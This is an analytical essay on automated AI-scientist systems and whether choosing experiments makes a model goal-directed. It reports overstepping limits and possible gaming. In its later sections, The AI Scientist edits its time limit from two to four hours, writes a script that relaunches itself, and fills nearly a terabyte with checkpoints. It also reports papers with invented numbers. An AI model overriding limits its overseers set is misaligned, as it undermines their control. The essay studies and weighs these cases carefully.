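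Two other systems from 2025 proposed experiments that people then carried out. Google's AI co-scientist uses several language-model agents to generate, criticise and rank hypotheses. Scientists give it a research goal and choose which of its proposals to test in their own laboratories. Robin, from the non-profit FutureHouse, proposes laboratory tests and candidate drugs for a disease. People run the tests, and another agent analyses the data to inform the next round of proposals.

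The loop is still closed if people in the laboratory carry out the experiment the system chose, but not if they pick from a list of its proposals. Either way, they control the equipment and can refuse to extend an experiment.

| System | Who picks the question | Who picks the next experiment | Who runs it | What returns to the model | What the model may change | Who decides to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
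| Coscientist (reaction test) | Researchers | Language model | A program looks up the known yield | The yield | The next set of conditions | A cap on the number of rounds |
| The AI Scientist, version 1 | Model, within a human-written template | Language model | Harness | Results, errors and time-outs | Experiment script, plotting script, notes and paper | Model, up to five experiments with four repairs each |
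| The AI Scientist, version 2 | Model, within a theme set by people, who also chose three ideas for the workshop | Scaffold code and language models | Harness | Results, errors and comments on figures | Scripts that it writes itself, and some measures of success | Rules for each stage and the computing budget |
| CodeScientist | A person, from a list by the model | Language model, within a fixed plan | Sandbox | Output, errors and costs | Experiment code | Model, within limits on debugging, cost and time |
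| AI co-scientist | Scientists | Scientists, from a ranked list by the model | People in laboratories | Scientists' comments and findings | Hypotheses and research plans | Scientists |
| Robin | People name a disease | Language models propose it | People in laboratories | Laboratory data | Hypotheses and candidate drugs | People |

In three of these systems, CodeScientist and both versions of The AI Scientist, the language model writes a program that runs without a person reading it first. These three give the model the most opportunity to do something its designers did not plan for. None of them lets the model set its own total budget, but a limit is safer in a program that the model's code cannot access.

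### Independent checks

Nearly all the results so far come from the developers. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, ran version 1 with GPT-4o on their own topic, reducing the energy use of recommender systems (programs that suggest films or products). Writing the template took them about 15 hours, though they had expected to need only a prompt.

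The system added ten ideas to the two that the researchers had supplied and labelled all twelve as new, although several were well known. Beel and colleagues also found that the system's scores for interest, feasibility and novelty had no apparent effect on what it did next; only the separate label of new or not new did. The scores therefore hardly served as a rule for choosing experiments.

Five of the twelve ideas failed because of coding errors that the system could not repair. This roughly matches the developers' figures, in which about half of GPT-4o's ideas that passed the novelty check got through their experiments. Some of the code that did run was wrong. In one project, the script was supposed to try four values of a setting but used only the first. The system also failed to rerun the standard method for comparison, which made its own method look better than it could have been.

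Beel and colleagues recorded how much the experiment script grew from one round to the next, which gives a rough idea of how much each result changed the next experiment. In the first round, Aider added an average of 529 characters to a 6,260-character script, but in the fifth it added only 21. In four of the seven projects that ran, the script's length changed by at most four characters in total after the first round. Replacing one number with another can leave the length unchanged, and Aider may have stopped before the fifth round, but some of these projects probably made little use of the loop's feedback.

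Four of the seven finished papers contained wrong or invented numbers. One paper claimed that its method saved energy because training time had fallen from 116 to 115 seconds, although the method used more memory. The system's own reviewer recommended rejecting all seven papers but missed the most serious faults. It did no better on ten papers written by people, rejecting nine and accepting one that human reviewers had turned down.

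Each paper cost about 6 dollars for the language model and took three and a half hours of human work. Beel and colleagues likened the papers to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate in a hurry. Their evaluation used only one dataset and one template, so the failure rate could well differ in other fields.

Yamada and colleagues (2026) report that the system's papers have improved as it has used newer language models, but the scores in that comparison come from a newer version of the automated reviewer. On submissions to ICLR 2025, this reviewer accepted 83% of the papers that the conference had accepted, but also 52% of those that the conference had rejected, about as many as random decisions would. A rise in its scores probably reflects some real improvement, but we can't tell how much.

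### Where autonomy stands in 2026

In tests from 2026, writing and running code was no longer the main obstacle. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing for each question. The papers' own authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. Two papers are a small sample, but the graders knew these questions far better than an ordinary reviewer would, and the models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes a similar distinction between automating the research process and discovering new concepts.

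*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026), published in October, reports more success with Station, an environment in which about six agents work side by side. People supply the main research question and the experimental set-up. Each agent then chooses its own direction, runs experiments, and publishes papers for the other agents to read. Du and Chung took three of the questions from recent conference papers and withheld those papers' findings from the agents. Du and Chung then divided each paper's findings into 10 to 12 parts and counted how many appeared in Station's reports.

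On average, Station recovered 62.7% of the findings. With the same newer models and experiment time, version 2 of The AI Scientist recovered between 14.4% and 20.6%, depending on the model, so putting 2026 models into a 2025 scaffold was not enough to match Station. Station's scores ranged from 75.8% on whether a game-playing network forms internal plans to 41.9% on how networks store information over time. On the memory question, the agents had to train the networks themselves and often tried to improve memory performance instead of explaining how the memory worked. Du and Chung developed Station and ran the competing systems themselves, so an independent comparison would be useful. A language model graded the reports, although a blind expert assessment largely agreed with its grades.

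Du and Chung were concerned that agents would drop hard questions for easier ones, so they added two features to prevent it. A supervisor agent, which cannot run experiments itself, holds the others to their proposed direction for a fixed period. Every fifty steps, each agent also receives a prompt to reassess its work, often from the point of view of a human researcher. Without both features, the share of findings recovered on the planning question fell from 75.8% to 57.9%, and the agents changed direction more often. Even with much stronger models, a closed loop did not reliably keep the agents on one line of research, and some of their persistence came from rules and prompts that people had written.

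## When choosing an experiment counts as agency

Software engineers usually call a system agentic when a language model uses tools (programs that carry out its commands) in a loop. Both versions of The AI Scientist are agentic in this sense, which anyone can confirm by reading the scaffold.

The safety question uses the same word for acting for the sake of an outcome. An argument that mixes the two senses can look convincing:

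1. A language model that chooses and runs experiments in a loop is an agent.
2. Agents work towards the outcomes they prefer and get around obstacles.
3. Therefore a language model that chooses and runs experiments will work towards the outcomes it prefers and get around obstacles.

The first line is true in the engineers' sense and the second in the safety sense, but the conclusion follows only if both are true in the same sense. A system can fit either sense without fitting the other. Suppose a scaffold tells the model to pick each new learning rate by rolling an electronic die. The model calls tools and receives results, but its choices don't favour any result over another. A chess network that proposes a move as soon as it sees the board calls no tools, but its moves serve to win the game.

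To repair the argument, someone would have to show that models in such loops act for the sake of outcomes. The evidence needed to show this depends on which account of agency one accepts.

### Four accounts of agency

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe three pillars of agency, each of which comes in degrees: affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. A person with locked-in syndrome, who cannot move, has no affordances, however intelligent they are. Intelligence covers knowledge and the ability to learn and reason with it. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome to another when the facts alone don't settle which is better. For example, a programmer could build a chess program to lose as easily as to win. The paper argues that because the choice of goal is arbitrary in this way, a system needs a persistent state that keeps track of the choice while it acts. The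 paper also claims that an AI needs all three pillars to pose the dangers it describes, and that removing any one would prevent most of them.

On this account, a classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities has no goal, because the observations determine what it should answer. If its designers artificially give one class twice the weight of another, it has a preference. The weighted classifier needs no memory between inputs, so a persistent state cannot just mean memory of earlier steps. A language model's goal could be in its weights, in an instruction that the scaffold repeats, or in notes the model writes for itself.

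According to *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), the philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so is useful for predicting its behaviour. Someone playing against a chess computer can't follow its calculations, but can predict that it will take an undefended queen because that helps it win. Dennett calls this way of predicting the *intentional stance*, and it does not require any particular mechanism inside the machine.

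*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent roughly as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A policy is the rule that links what a system observes to what it does. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

Their main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9, and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. Choosing right gets it the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.7, and choosing left with probability 0.3. If an experimenter swaps the cheese's two probabilities and the mouse has enough trials to learn this, it starts to choose left, whereas a mouse that turned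 right out of habit would keep turning right.

A system can adapt without being an agent, as a weather forecast does when the climate changes. The formal test therefore also cuts the link between the choice and its effects. If the mouse has learned that it slides to a random square whatever it does, moving the cheese should no longer affect its choice. A forecast fails the test because it continues to follow the weather even though it has no influence on it, so its effects were never the reason it changed.

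MacDermott and colleagues turn Dennett's idea into a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it acts at random. For a single choice among $n$ options, the measure is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log \pi_\beta(d \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right], \qquad \pi_\beta(d \mid s) \propto e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s]}.$$

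Here $\pi$ is the system's actual behaviour, $s$ is what it observes, $d$ is its action, and $U$ is the score that the supposed goal assigns to each outcome. The prediction $\pi_\beta$ gives more probability to actions that lead to higher scores. At $\beta = 0$ all actions are equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the probability concentrates on the best action. The formula uses whichever $\beta$ fits the behaviour best, so a system that often chooses poor actions can still count as pursuing a goal.

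Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting prediction also gives 80%, and its average log probability is −0.50, using natural logarithms. A coin flip gets −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options, and so does one that always runs away from it, because both behaviours are equally unlikely to happen by chance. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that a system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect.

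### Five systems under the four accounts

The table applies these accounts to a thermostat, three ways of choosing a learning rate, and the closed loop of an automated scientist. Kenton and colleagues give the verdict on the thermostat under their own definition, and the other verdicts come from applying the definitions. A fixed grid search tries settings listed in advance. A Bayesian optimiser fits a statistical model to the results so far, then uses a formula to pick the next setting.

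| System | Three pillars | Intentional stance | Adapts for the sake of effects | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | A goal and one switch, almost no intelligence | A goal adds little to a description of the switch | No, unless its designers are included | Maximum, for the set temperature |
| Fixed grid search | No goal in its choice of runs | The list predicts every run | No | Zero, for low error |
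| Bayesian optimiser | All three, within a narrow task | Useful | Yes, if learning from results counts | High, for the quantity it seeks |
| Language model asked once | Intelligence and perhaps a trained preference, few affordances | Useful mainly for the goal of answering well | Only if the answer depends on what follows from it | Zero for low error, if nobody runs the experiment |
| Language model in a closed loop | All three, if tuning or the prompt supplies a preference | Useful if a goal predicts better than habit | Needs a test | Needs a measurement |

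The accounts disagree most clearly about the thermostat. It always switches the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, so the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees predicts its behaviour perfectly, and its MEG is 0.69 per reading. But if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch the device on when the room is cold, making the room colder. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that the thermostat is not an agent, although the thermostat together with its designers is one, because designers who knew about the cooler would have built it differently. With the cooler, its MEG would still be 0.69, because always getting the worst result scores as high as always getting the best.

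Kenton and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about most systems trained by reinforcement learning. During training, the policy changes in response to the consequences of its actions, so the training process is an agent. The finished policy generally is not, because its weights no longer change.

The AI Scientist's weights stay the same during a project, but the results go into the prompt and can change what the model does next. Similarly, the Bayesian optimiser's formula is fixed, but if high learning rates work best, it will choose high ones after a few runs. Its policy has adapted only if "policy" means the current choice of rate rather than the whole formula. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision depends on which variables the analyst includes. For an automated scientist, the choice during a project seems the better variable, since that is when the system could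 interfere with the limits placed on it.

The grid search shows how little the definition requires. The harness would run the same twenty learning rates overnight even if they affected the errors differently, so its choice of experiments fails the adaptation test. But if a final line of code installs the rate with the lowest error, that choice would change with the errors and therefore passes, although the program only has to sort a table. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that other writers use a much stronger notion of agency, one that includes planning and self-awareness.

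The grid search also shows a weakness in measuring goals by how well they predict behaviour. It runs each of the twenty rates once, so on average its errors are no lower than those from random choices, and it scores zero for the goal of low error. But it scores the maximum of about 3.0, the natural logarithm of 20, for the "goal" of running the next rate on the list. Almost any regular behaviour can look purposeful if people choose the goal after seeing it. The claim that a system edited its time limit because it wanted more time could be mistaken in the same way if nobody proposed that goal before seeing the edit.

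Suppose the language model asked once suggests a learning rate of 0.01. If nobody runs the experiment, its MEG for reducing the network's errors is zero, because the answer can't affect them. If a harness runs every suggestion, the same answers from the same weights can score highly. To apply the adaptation test instead, we could change the prompt to describe a network that needs higher rates, and the suggested rate would probably rise. We could then add that nobody will run the experiment. If the suggestion still rises, the result of the run was not the reason, and the model is acting like a forecaster. It could still have another goal, such as giving an answer that a human rater would like.

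Closing the loop supplies much of what the pillars require. The experiment script gives the model affordances, and the repeated instructions and accumulated results give it a persistent state. The loop alone does not give the model a preference between outcomes, which would have to come from tuning, the prompt or imitating people.

Under the intentional stance, we compare the prediction that the model will do whatever helps finish the project with the prediction that it will write what programmers usually write at that point. These predictions often agree, because programmers usually want to finish their projects too. MEG doesn't separate them because it compares a goal with random choice rather than with habit, so a habit that usually serves the goal can score as highly as real pursuit of it. The adaptation test can separate them, but only where the habit and the goal would lead to different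 actions.

### Whether relabelling a classifier makes it a player

Bengio and colleagues contrast a chess program, which prefers winning to losing, with a classifier, which has no preference. One objection is that the same model could fit both descriptions. Suppose developers train a model to classify chess moves by quality, then connect it to a board that plays the top-rated move. They now have a chess player, though nothing inside the model has changed. "Non-agentic" would then describe how people use a model and offer little assurance about the model itself. By the same reasoning, a model that rates experiments by usefulness becomes an experiment selector once a harness runs the top-rated one.

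The best reply is to accept that the model and the board together play chess. A capable agent is dangerous because it selects its outputs for their effects, and would change them to get the same result if people responded differently. To check for this, the developers could connect the model to a board that plays the lowest-rated move. A classifier would give the same ratings as before and lose. A system that chose its ratings in order to win would, once it learned about the new board, give the worst moves the highest ratings. This difference is in the models themselves, so relabelling doesn't remove it.

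How a developer trains the model affects whether it adjusts its move ratings to the board. If the developer trains it to match a fixed verdict on each move, adjusting to the board won't improve its training score. If the developer rewards it for winning games, and the board sometimes plays the top-rated move and sometimes the lowest-rated, the model may learn to adjust its ratings to the board.

The reply works only when just one answer would be accurate. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a prediction can influence what it predicts. A trusted forecast that a bank will fail may lead customers to withdraw their money and so cause the failure, while a forecast that it will survive may keep it open. Either forecast would then be accurate, so accuracy does not determine which one the system gives. They also warn that a system built to maximise its long-run accuracy could benefit from making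 the world more predictable. They suggest asking instead about a hypothetical world in which the system's answer has no effect.

I find the reply persuasive for a predictor trained only for accuracy and whose questions avoid this problem. It is much less persuasive for the language models inside today's automated scientists, because their developers have also trained them on human ratings or test results. The reply also doesn't show that the combined system is safe, since a harness that always runs the top-rated experiment will pursue whatever the ratings measure.

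### How fully language models pursue a goal they are given

Having a goal is one thing, and using all of one's abilities to pursue it is another. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured the latter. Their score compares how well a model does on a task with how well it could do:

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{full}} - R_{\text{random}}},$$

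where each $R$ is an average result. $R_{\text{random}}$ comes from random choices, and $R_{\text{full}}$ is the result expected if the model made full use of its abilities. A weak model can therefore score 1 by doing its best, and a strong one can score low by not trying.

The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulated world of three to five blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and each measurement had a typical error of 10%. The researchers told the models that repeated measurements would give a better estimate.

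To find $R_{\text{full}}$, Everitt and colleagues first asked each model only to estimate the height of a block. They then simulated the towers it would build if it made errors of the same size in the larger task. Suppose random pairs of blocks average 15 cm, the simulated towers 17.4 cm and the model's real towers 16.6 cm. The model then scores (16.6 − 15)/(17.4 − 15), or about 0.67.

Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring heights was only one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and went ahead with a poor tower anyway. Telling models to "really go for it" improved their results, but they still fell well short of full goal-directedness.

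A measurement is a small experiment, so this result bears directly on the claim about automated scientists. The models worked in a closed loop: they had an explicit goal, chose their own measurements and received the results. But they did not gather the information they needed for that goal. Choosing experiments was evidently not enough to make these models use their full abilities to pursue a goal.

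The models did better at carrying out plans. In another task, the model had to build two towers of nearly equal height while the program replaced one action in five with a random one and sometimes inserted irrelevant text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high. In a further test, a tower of 15 blocks collapsed partway through, and the model could rebuild it or give up. Models that scored higher on the main tasks generally rebuilt more, although the Gemini models were exceptions. A model can therefore be careless about gathering information and still persist after a setback, and persistence is closer to what working around a time limit would require.

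The score covers only the goal stated in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their outputs short and finish promptly, which would compete with careful measurement. A model with that tendency might well make a one-line change to a time limit instead of doing the longer work of speeding up its code.

The method also assumes that models use their abilities more fully on the small tasks than on the large ones. If a model fell short of its ability when it estimated single heights too, the researchers underestimated that ability and the model's score is too high. They ran the tests in March and April 2025 and left out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's responses. More recent models may score quite differently.

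### Observable marks of agency

Most signs of agency in these accounts appear only when an observer changes the circumstances and compares the behaviour before and after, so a single log of purposeful-looking behaviour is weak evidence. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) similarly describes reports of AI systems scheming against their users as often anecdotal and hard to interpret without clear hypotheses and controls.

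An observer can look for the following marks in the language model alone or in the whole system, and the answers may differ. None is decisive by itself, but a system that acts for the sake of an outcome should show several of them:

- It stops taking an action once it has learned that the action no longer leads to the outcome.
- Its choices stop following changes in the facts when it has learned that those choices have no effect.
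- When one route to the outcome is closed, it takes another, even one that looks nothing like the first.
- A goal that the observer named in advance predicts its actions better than habit does, including in cases where the two call for different actions.
- It keeps pursuing the same outcome over many steps, after the scaffold has stopped repeating the instruction.
- It uses abilities for the goal that it has shown in simpler tasks, and it continues after setbacks.
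- Its answers depart from its best estimate when a less accurate answer would bring the outcome about.

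## What The AI Scientist did to its time limit

We know about The AI Scientist's edit to its time limit from three accounts, all by people who built the system or worked with them. The August 2024 paper by Lu and colleagues gives it one sentence, in a paragraph on running the system's code safely. Sakana AI showed screenshots of two edits in its announcement of the system, under the heading "The AI Scientist Bloopers". *AI Finds A Way* retold the story in August 2026 with new details from Cong Lu. Lu and Jeff Clune are authors of both papers, so the 2026 account is largely the developers' own recollection and does not independently confirm the earlier ones.

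The 2024 paper also describes a script that kept restarting itself and another that filled nearly a terabyte of storage. Some readers interpreted the three events together as a system acquiring more computing time, copies of itself and storage. Whether the evidence supports that interpretation depends on which file the system edited, what instructions it had, and what the edits achieved.

### From two hours to four

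The harness limited each experiment to two hours and returned time-outs to the language model as errors to fix. Lu and colleagues write that "in some cases" the system then tried to extend the limit instead of shortening the experiment.

In one of Sakana AI's screenshots, the model's output includes a note that run 2 timed out after 7,200 seconds (two hours), followed by a proposal to change the experiment script, experiment.py, to "Increase the timeout limit or add a mechanism to handle timeouts". According to *AI Finds A Way*, the new limit was four hours.

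The developers describe all of these edits as attempts, and they don't report that any experiment ran for longer than two hours. Suppose the training needed three hours. If the only limit was a line in the experiment script, changing 7,200 seconds to 14,400 would have let it finish. If the harness also enforced its own two-hour limit, it would have stopped the script then regardless of the number in the file, and the model would have received another time-out.

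The developers also don't explain why the experiment took so long. Lu and colleagues mention a template whose training run finishes within a few minutes. An experiment would have needed far more training, a much slower method, or a bug to exceed two hours. If the script was stuck in an endless loop, extending the limit to four hours would not have helped. If it was just slow, the model could perhaps have trained the network for fewer steps, although that might have made the comparison with the original results unfair. Lu and colleagues imply that the model could have made the experiment faster, but nobody else can check this without the script.

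### The script that started itself

Sakana AI's other screenshot shows the relaunch. In this run, the model added a system call to the experiment script, which told the operating system to start the same script again. The model wrote that the change "will ensure the next experiment is automatically started after the current one completes".

*AI Finds A Way* identifies the call as Python's os.system, which helps explain what went wrong. The harness starts the script, and when the script reaches the new line, it starts a second copy. The second copy reaches the same line and starts a third, and so on without end. Normally, os.system waits until the command it started has finished, so every copy stays open while it waits for the next one, and the number of open programs keeps growing. Lu and colleagues report this kind of uncontrolled increase and say that somebody eventually had to step in.

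Lu and colleagues write that the system wrote code to "relaunch itself", but the code started new copies of the experiment script, not of The AI Scientist as a whole. The language model ran outside that script, so the copies could not plan research or edit code.

The wording of the prompt may explain this. It includes the exact command for running the experiment script and a statement that after each change "we will run the command". It then adds in capital letters that the proposed change "MUST USE THIS COMMAND FORMAT". The developers presumably meant that the edited script must still work when the harness launches it with that command. But the sentence can also mean that the change itself should include the command. A model that read it this way might well add a line to launch the next run, and the explanation in the screenshot fits that reading.

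This explanation is plausible, but it is an inference. One could test it by giving the same model a clearer prompt and seeing whether it still adds the relaunch, but none of the three accounts reports such a test. Even if the model misunderstood who was supposed to launch the next run, that wouldn't explain why it wrote no condition to stop the chain. The same prompt states a maximum number of runs, which a script that restarts itself forever will exceed.

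### A terabyte of checkpoints and a missing folder

A checkpoint is a copy of a network's weights saved during training. Researchers usually save a few so that they can resume after a crash or compare early and late stages. In one run, the model edited the code to save a checkpoint after every update step, and the files took up nearly a terabyte. Even a small network can fill a terabyte quite quickly this way, since 25,000 checkpoints of 40 megabytes each are enough.

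Lu and colleagues give this incident one sentence. Neither Sakana AI's 2024 announcement nor the 2026 account mentions it, and the developers have not said what the checkpoints were for. There is no sign that the model got around a storage limit, and Lu and colleagues recommend that anyone running the system set one, which suggests that they had none at the time. The incident shows that the model could write very wasteful code, but it is weak evidence that the system was trying to acquire storage.

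Lu and colleagues also describe a case where the lack of guardrails helped them. They had forgotten to create the results folder in the template on grokking, and a script that tries to save to a missing folder normally stops with an error. In every successful run that produced a paper, The AI Scientist noticed this error and fixed it.

"Every" is less impressive than it sounds, because a run that never fixed the error would have had no results to write about. But the paper's figures give some idea of how common the repair may have been. The four language models produced 204 ideas for the grokking template, of which 180 passed the novelty check, 115 got through their experiments and 104 became papers. If the folder was missing throughout, the system made this repair in at least 104 projects. The missing folder may also have caused some of the 65 failures during experiments, but Lu and colleagues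 don't say how many.

Creating the folder and raising the limit look similar because in both cases the model received an error and changed the experiment script in a way that might make the error go away. The developers were pleased that it created the folder, which they had forgotten, but worried that it raised the limit, which they had chosen. Whether the model could have known this difference depends on where the limit was located and what information the prompts gave about it.

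### Which code the system changed

In its 2024 announcement, Sakana AI wrote that the system "tried to modify its own code" to extend the time limit, and described it as "modifying and launching its own execution script". The system's task was to change the experiment script, so an edit to that file is much less surprising than a rewrite of the harness. Rewriting the harness would have been a serious matter, and readers could easily take Sakana AI's wording to mean that the system had done so.

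The evidence strongly suggests that both changes were to the experiment script. The screenshot of the limit edit shows experiment.py as the file to change. Lu and colleagues say that the new code for the relaunch was "in the experiment file". *AI Finds A Way* introduces both images as changes to the system's "own execution scripts", but the same caption places the relaunch "within the experiment script".

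An outside reader found further support by comparing the screenshots with the code that Sakana AI had released. In the released version, the time limit is in the harness, a separate file that the model apparently cannot edit and perhaps cannot see. The code in the screenshot instead compares the current time with a starting time stored in a variable called og_t0. The released experiment scripts use the same variable to measure training time but contain no time limit.

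The reader inferred that an earlier version of the experiment script had contained its own limit, next to the training code, and that the model had changed that limit. This fits the evidence well, but no one can confirm it without the earlier script. Alternatively, the model might have written the limit itself in a previous edit, as the "mechanism to handle timeouts" mentioned in its text, and then raised it. The developers' accounts count against this, since Lu and colleagues refer to "our imposed time limits".

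The reader also found that the screenshots matched none of the released experiment logs. This is a little surprising, because Sakana AI had said it was releasing its full experimental results, and Lu and colleagues say they saved a copy of each file when they ran it. The screenshots most likely come from earlier runs, while the developers were still building the system. If so, the edit to the time limit shown in the screenshot did not occur in the experiments behind the paper's published totals.

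The reader posted a public request on GitHub, the site that hosts the code, asking the developers to clarify this. Their later publications do not resolve the question. *AI Finds A Way* reuses the images without saying which run or version of the code produced them. When Sakana AI announced the system's publication in *Nature* in 2026, it listed underdeveloped ideas, trouble with complex code and inaccurate citations among the limitations, but did not mention the edit to the time limit.

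### Whether the model had a rule to break

The prompt for the experiments does not mention a time limit. The outside reader found no instruction about the limit in the other released prompts or in the code comments, and nothing explaining the difference between the experiment script and the harness.

The closest thing to a rule about resources in the published prompts is a warning in the earlier prompt for proposing ideas that the model "will not have access to any additional resources or datasets". This helps the model judge which ideas are feasible. It doesn't cover what the model may change once an experiment is under way, and the prompt for editing the script doesn't repeat it.

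The time-out showed the model that a limit of 7,200 seconds existed, but not whether the limit was a fixed condition or a default setting. A new research assistant might face the same uncertainty, and would probably ask someone before doubling the time on a shared computer. The AI Scientist had nobody to ask during a run, and after a time-out the harness prompted it to fix the code.

Judging from the released material, the model broke no explicit rule. However, the script in the screenshot may have come from an unreleased version, which could have included an instruction not to change the limit, in a comment next to it.

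Lu and colleagues describe the edit as "bypassing the experimenter's imposed constraints". This fairly describes what happened to the developers' intentions, since they had chosen the limit and expected it to hold. *AI Finds A Way* points out, in discussing other systems, that designers often leave constraints unstated because they expect an AI system to approach the task as a person would, but the system is bound only by the constraints they build in. A system can therefore override a constraint without having any information that it matters to the designers.

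### Where the accounts disagree

The three accounts agree that the system tried to extend a time limit and that a script relaunched itself, but they differ on several other points.

| | Lu and colleagues, 2024 | Sakana AI, 2024 | *AI Finds A Way*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit edits | "In some cases" | One case | One case, from two hours to four |
| What the system changed | "The code" | "Its own code" | Its "own execution scripts" |
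| End of the relaunch | Somebody stepped in | The script called itself endlessly | The script crashed |
| Checkpoints | Nearly a terabyte | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Missing folder | Fixed in every run that led to a paper | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Isolation of the code | "Minimal direct sandboxing" | Recommends a sandbox | "A controlled sandbox" |

Some of these differences are easy to reconcile. The relaunched script may have both crashed and left the developers with programs to shut down by hand. The short announcement may have left out the checkpoints and the folder to save space.

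The difference over the sandbox is harder to explain. In 2024, Lu and colleagues wrote that their implementation had "minimal direct sandboxing" and recommended running the system in a container with restricted internet access and limited storage. In the 2026 account, the developers say they let the system run code "within a controlled sandbox". *AI Finds A Way* adds that the system sometimes targeted "the *evaluation sandbox* itself", and calls the episode a case of breaking out of constraints.

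The 2024 description deserves more weight. It was written closer to the events, and in it the developers admitted a weakness in their own system, which they had no obvious reason to exaggerate. It also fits the events better. The checkpoints took up nearly a terabyte before anything stopped them, and the chain of scripts ran until somebody stepped in or it crashed. The system also occasionally imported Python libraries that the developers did not recognise. The developers may have used "controlled sandbox" to mean only that the code ran as a separate program with a time limit.

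The outside reader concluded that there was no sandbox, which is a stronger claim than "minimal" supports. But even if the sandbox was good, the accounts don't describe the system escaping from it. For the limit edit and the relaunch, they show the system changing a file it had been asked to change.

Sakana AI suggested sandboxing as a remedy for both. A container that capped storage and the number of programs would have limited the relaunch and the checkpoints. It would not by itself have prevented the limit edit, because the experiment script and any limit written into it would have been inside the container. Preventing that edit from taking effect requires enforcing the limit with something the model cannot edit, as the harness does in the released code. After a time-out, a model could still write a larger number into the experiment script, but the harness would ignore it.

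### What is settled, and what nobody outside can check

The developers' accounts and the screenshot show that, after at least one time-out, the system edited code to raise a two-hour limit to four hours. The file was very likely the experiment script, and the limit in it likely came from an early version of the template. Probably no instruction forbade the change. The relaunch may have come from a misread prompt, but the evidence for that is weaker, consisting of an ambiguous sentence and one line of the model's explanation.

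All three accounts leave out details that would help to interpret the edit, including the language model that made it, the template and the research idea. The coding assistant kept its history in view at every step, so the model's input may have included earlier errors and failed repairs. The accounts don't reproduce that history, so we can't know whether the model first tried to make the experiment faster. The 2026 caption says that the system "doubled down" on changing the limit, which might refer to repeated attempts or just be a joke about two hours becoming four.

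The biggest gap is how often the system did this. "In some cases" suggests more than one, but Lu and colleagues give no number and published a screenshot of only one case. If there were three, that would be about 0.5% of the 616 ideas in the reported runs, and the edit would look like a rare mistake. But the system could only react to a time-out when one occurred. If there were ten time-outs, three edits would be 30%, which would make raising the limit a fairly common response. And if the edits came from earlier runs, 616 is the wrong total to compare them with.

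The developers could probably settle the question if they still have the scripts they stored. They would need to count how many time-outs were followed by a longer limit, a shorter experiment or some other change in the next version of the script. Outsiders can do this only for the released runs, which apparently don't include the edit in the screenshot.

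## How to tell the pursuit of a goal from the repair of an error

At least five explanations fit the edit that raised The AI Scientist's time limit from two hours to four. The model may have been pursuing more time for its experiment, or only trying to get rid of an error. It may have misunderstood which code it was free to change, imitated what programmers usually do, or followed a habit it learned when training rewarded it for passing tests. *Model Incrimination* (2026), a paper on investigating suspicious behaviour by language models, argues that behaviour alone can't establish bad intent, because a confused model may do the same thing. But the explanations predict different behaviour in other circumstances, so experiments could tell many of them apart.

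### Five explanations of the same edit

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave the most alarmed reading in *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger* (2024), where he took the edit as an example of instrumental convergence. This is the thesis, associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that agents with very different final goals will tend to share intermediate aims such as gaining resources.

In its strongest form, the argument assumes very little about the model. Nobody told the system to obtain more computing time. It had a research task, the limit was in the way, and it tried to change the limit. The thesis predicts this from the task alone, without assuming malice, self-awareness or a wish to survive. Mowshowitz agrees that the case was harmless and welcomes it for that reason, as an early example of a problem that could be serious in a more capable system. He also counts the relaunched script and the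 checkpoints as the system getting more copies and more storage, but the argument is better without these examples, because an ambiguous prompt and wasteful code explain them at least as well.

Alexander (2024), in *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*, quotes an objection from Jimmy Koppel, a critic who had examined the system closely. Koppel says the coding assistant works by showing a language model an error and asking for a fix. If the error is a time-out, changing the time-out is an obvious answer. On this account, the model changed the time-out just as it would have added a missing bracket, and had no use for the extra two hours.

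A commenter on Mowshowitz's essay suggested that the model had misunderstood its task. Junior engineers sometimes raise a failing test's time-out or change what it checks because they think the aim is to make the test pass, rather than to find out whether the code works. The AI Scientist could have made a similar mistake, since nothing in the released prompts marked the time limit as different from any other setting. A misunderstanding would explain why the model treated the edit as allowed, but not why it made the edit.

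The model could be raising the limit because it imitates the programmers in its training text. If so, it might raise the limit even where that does no good.

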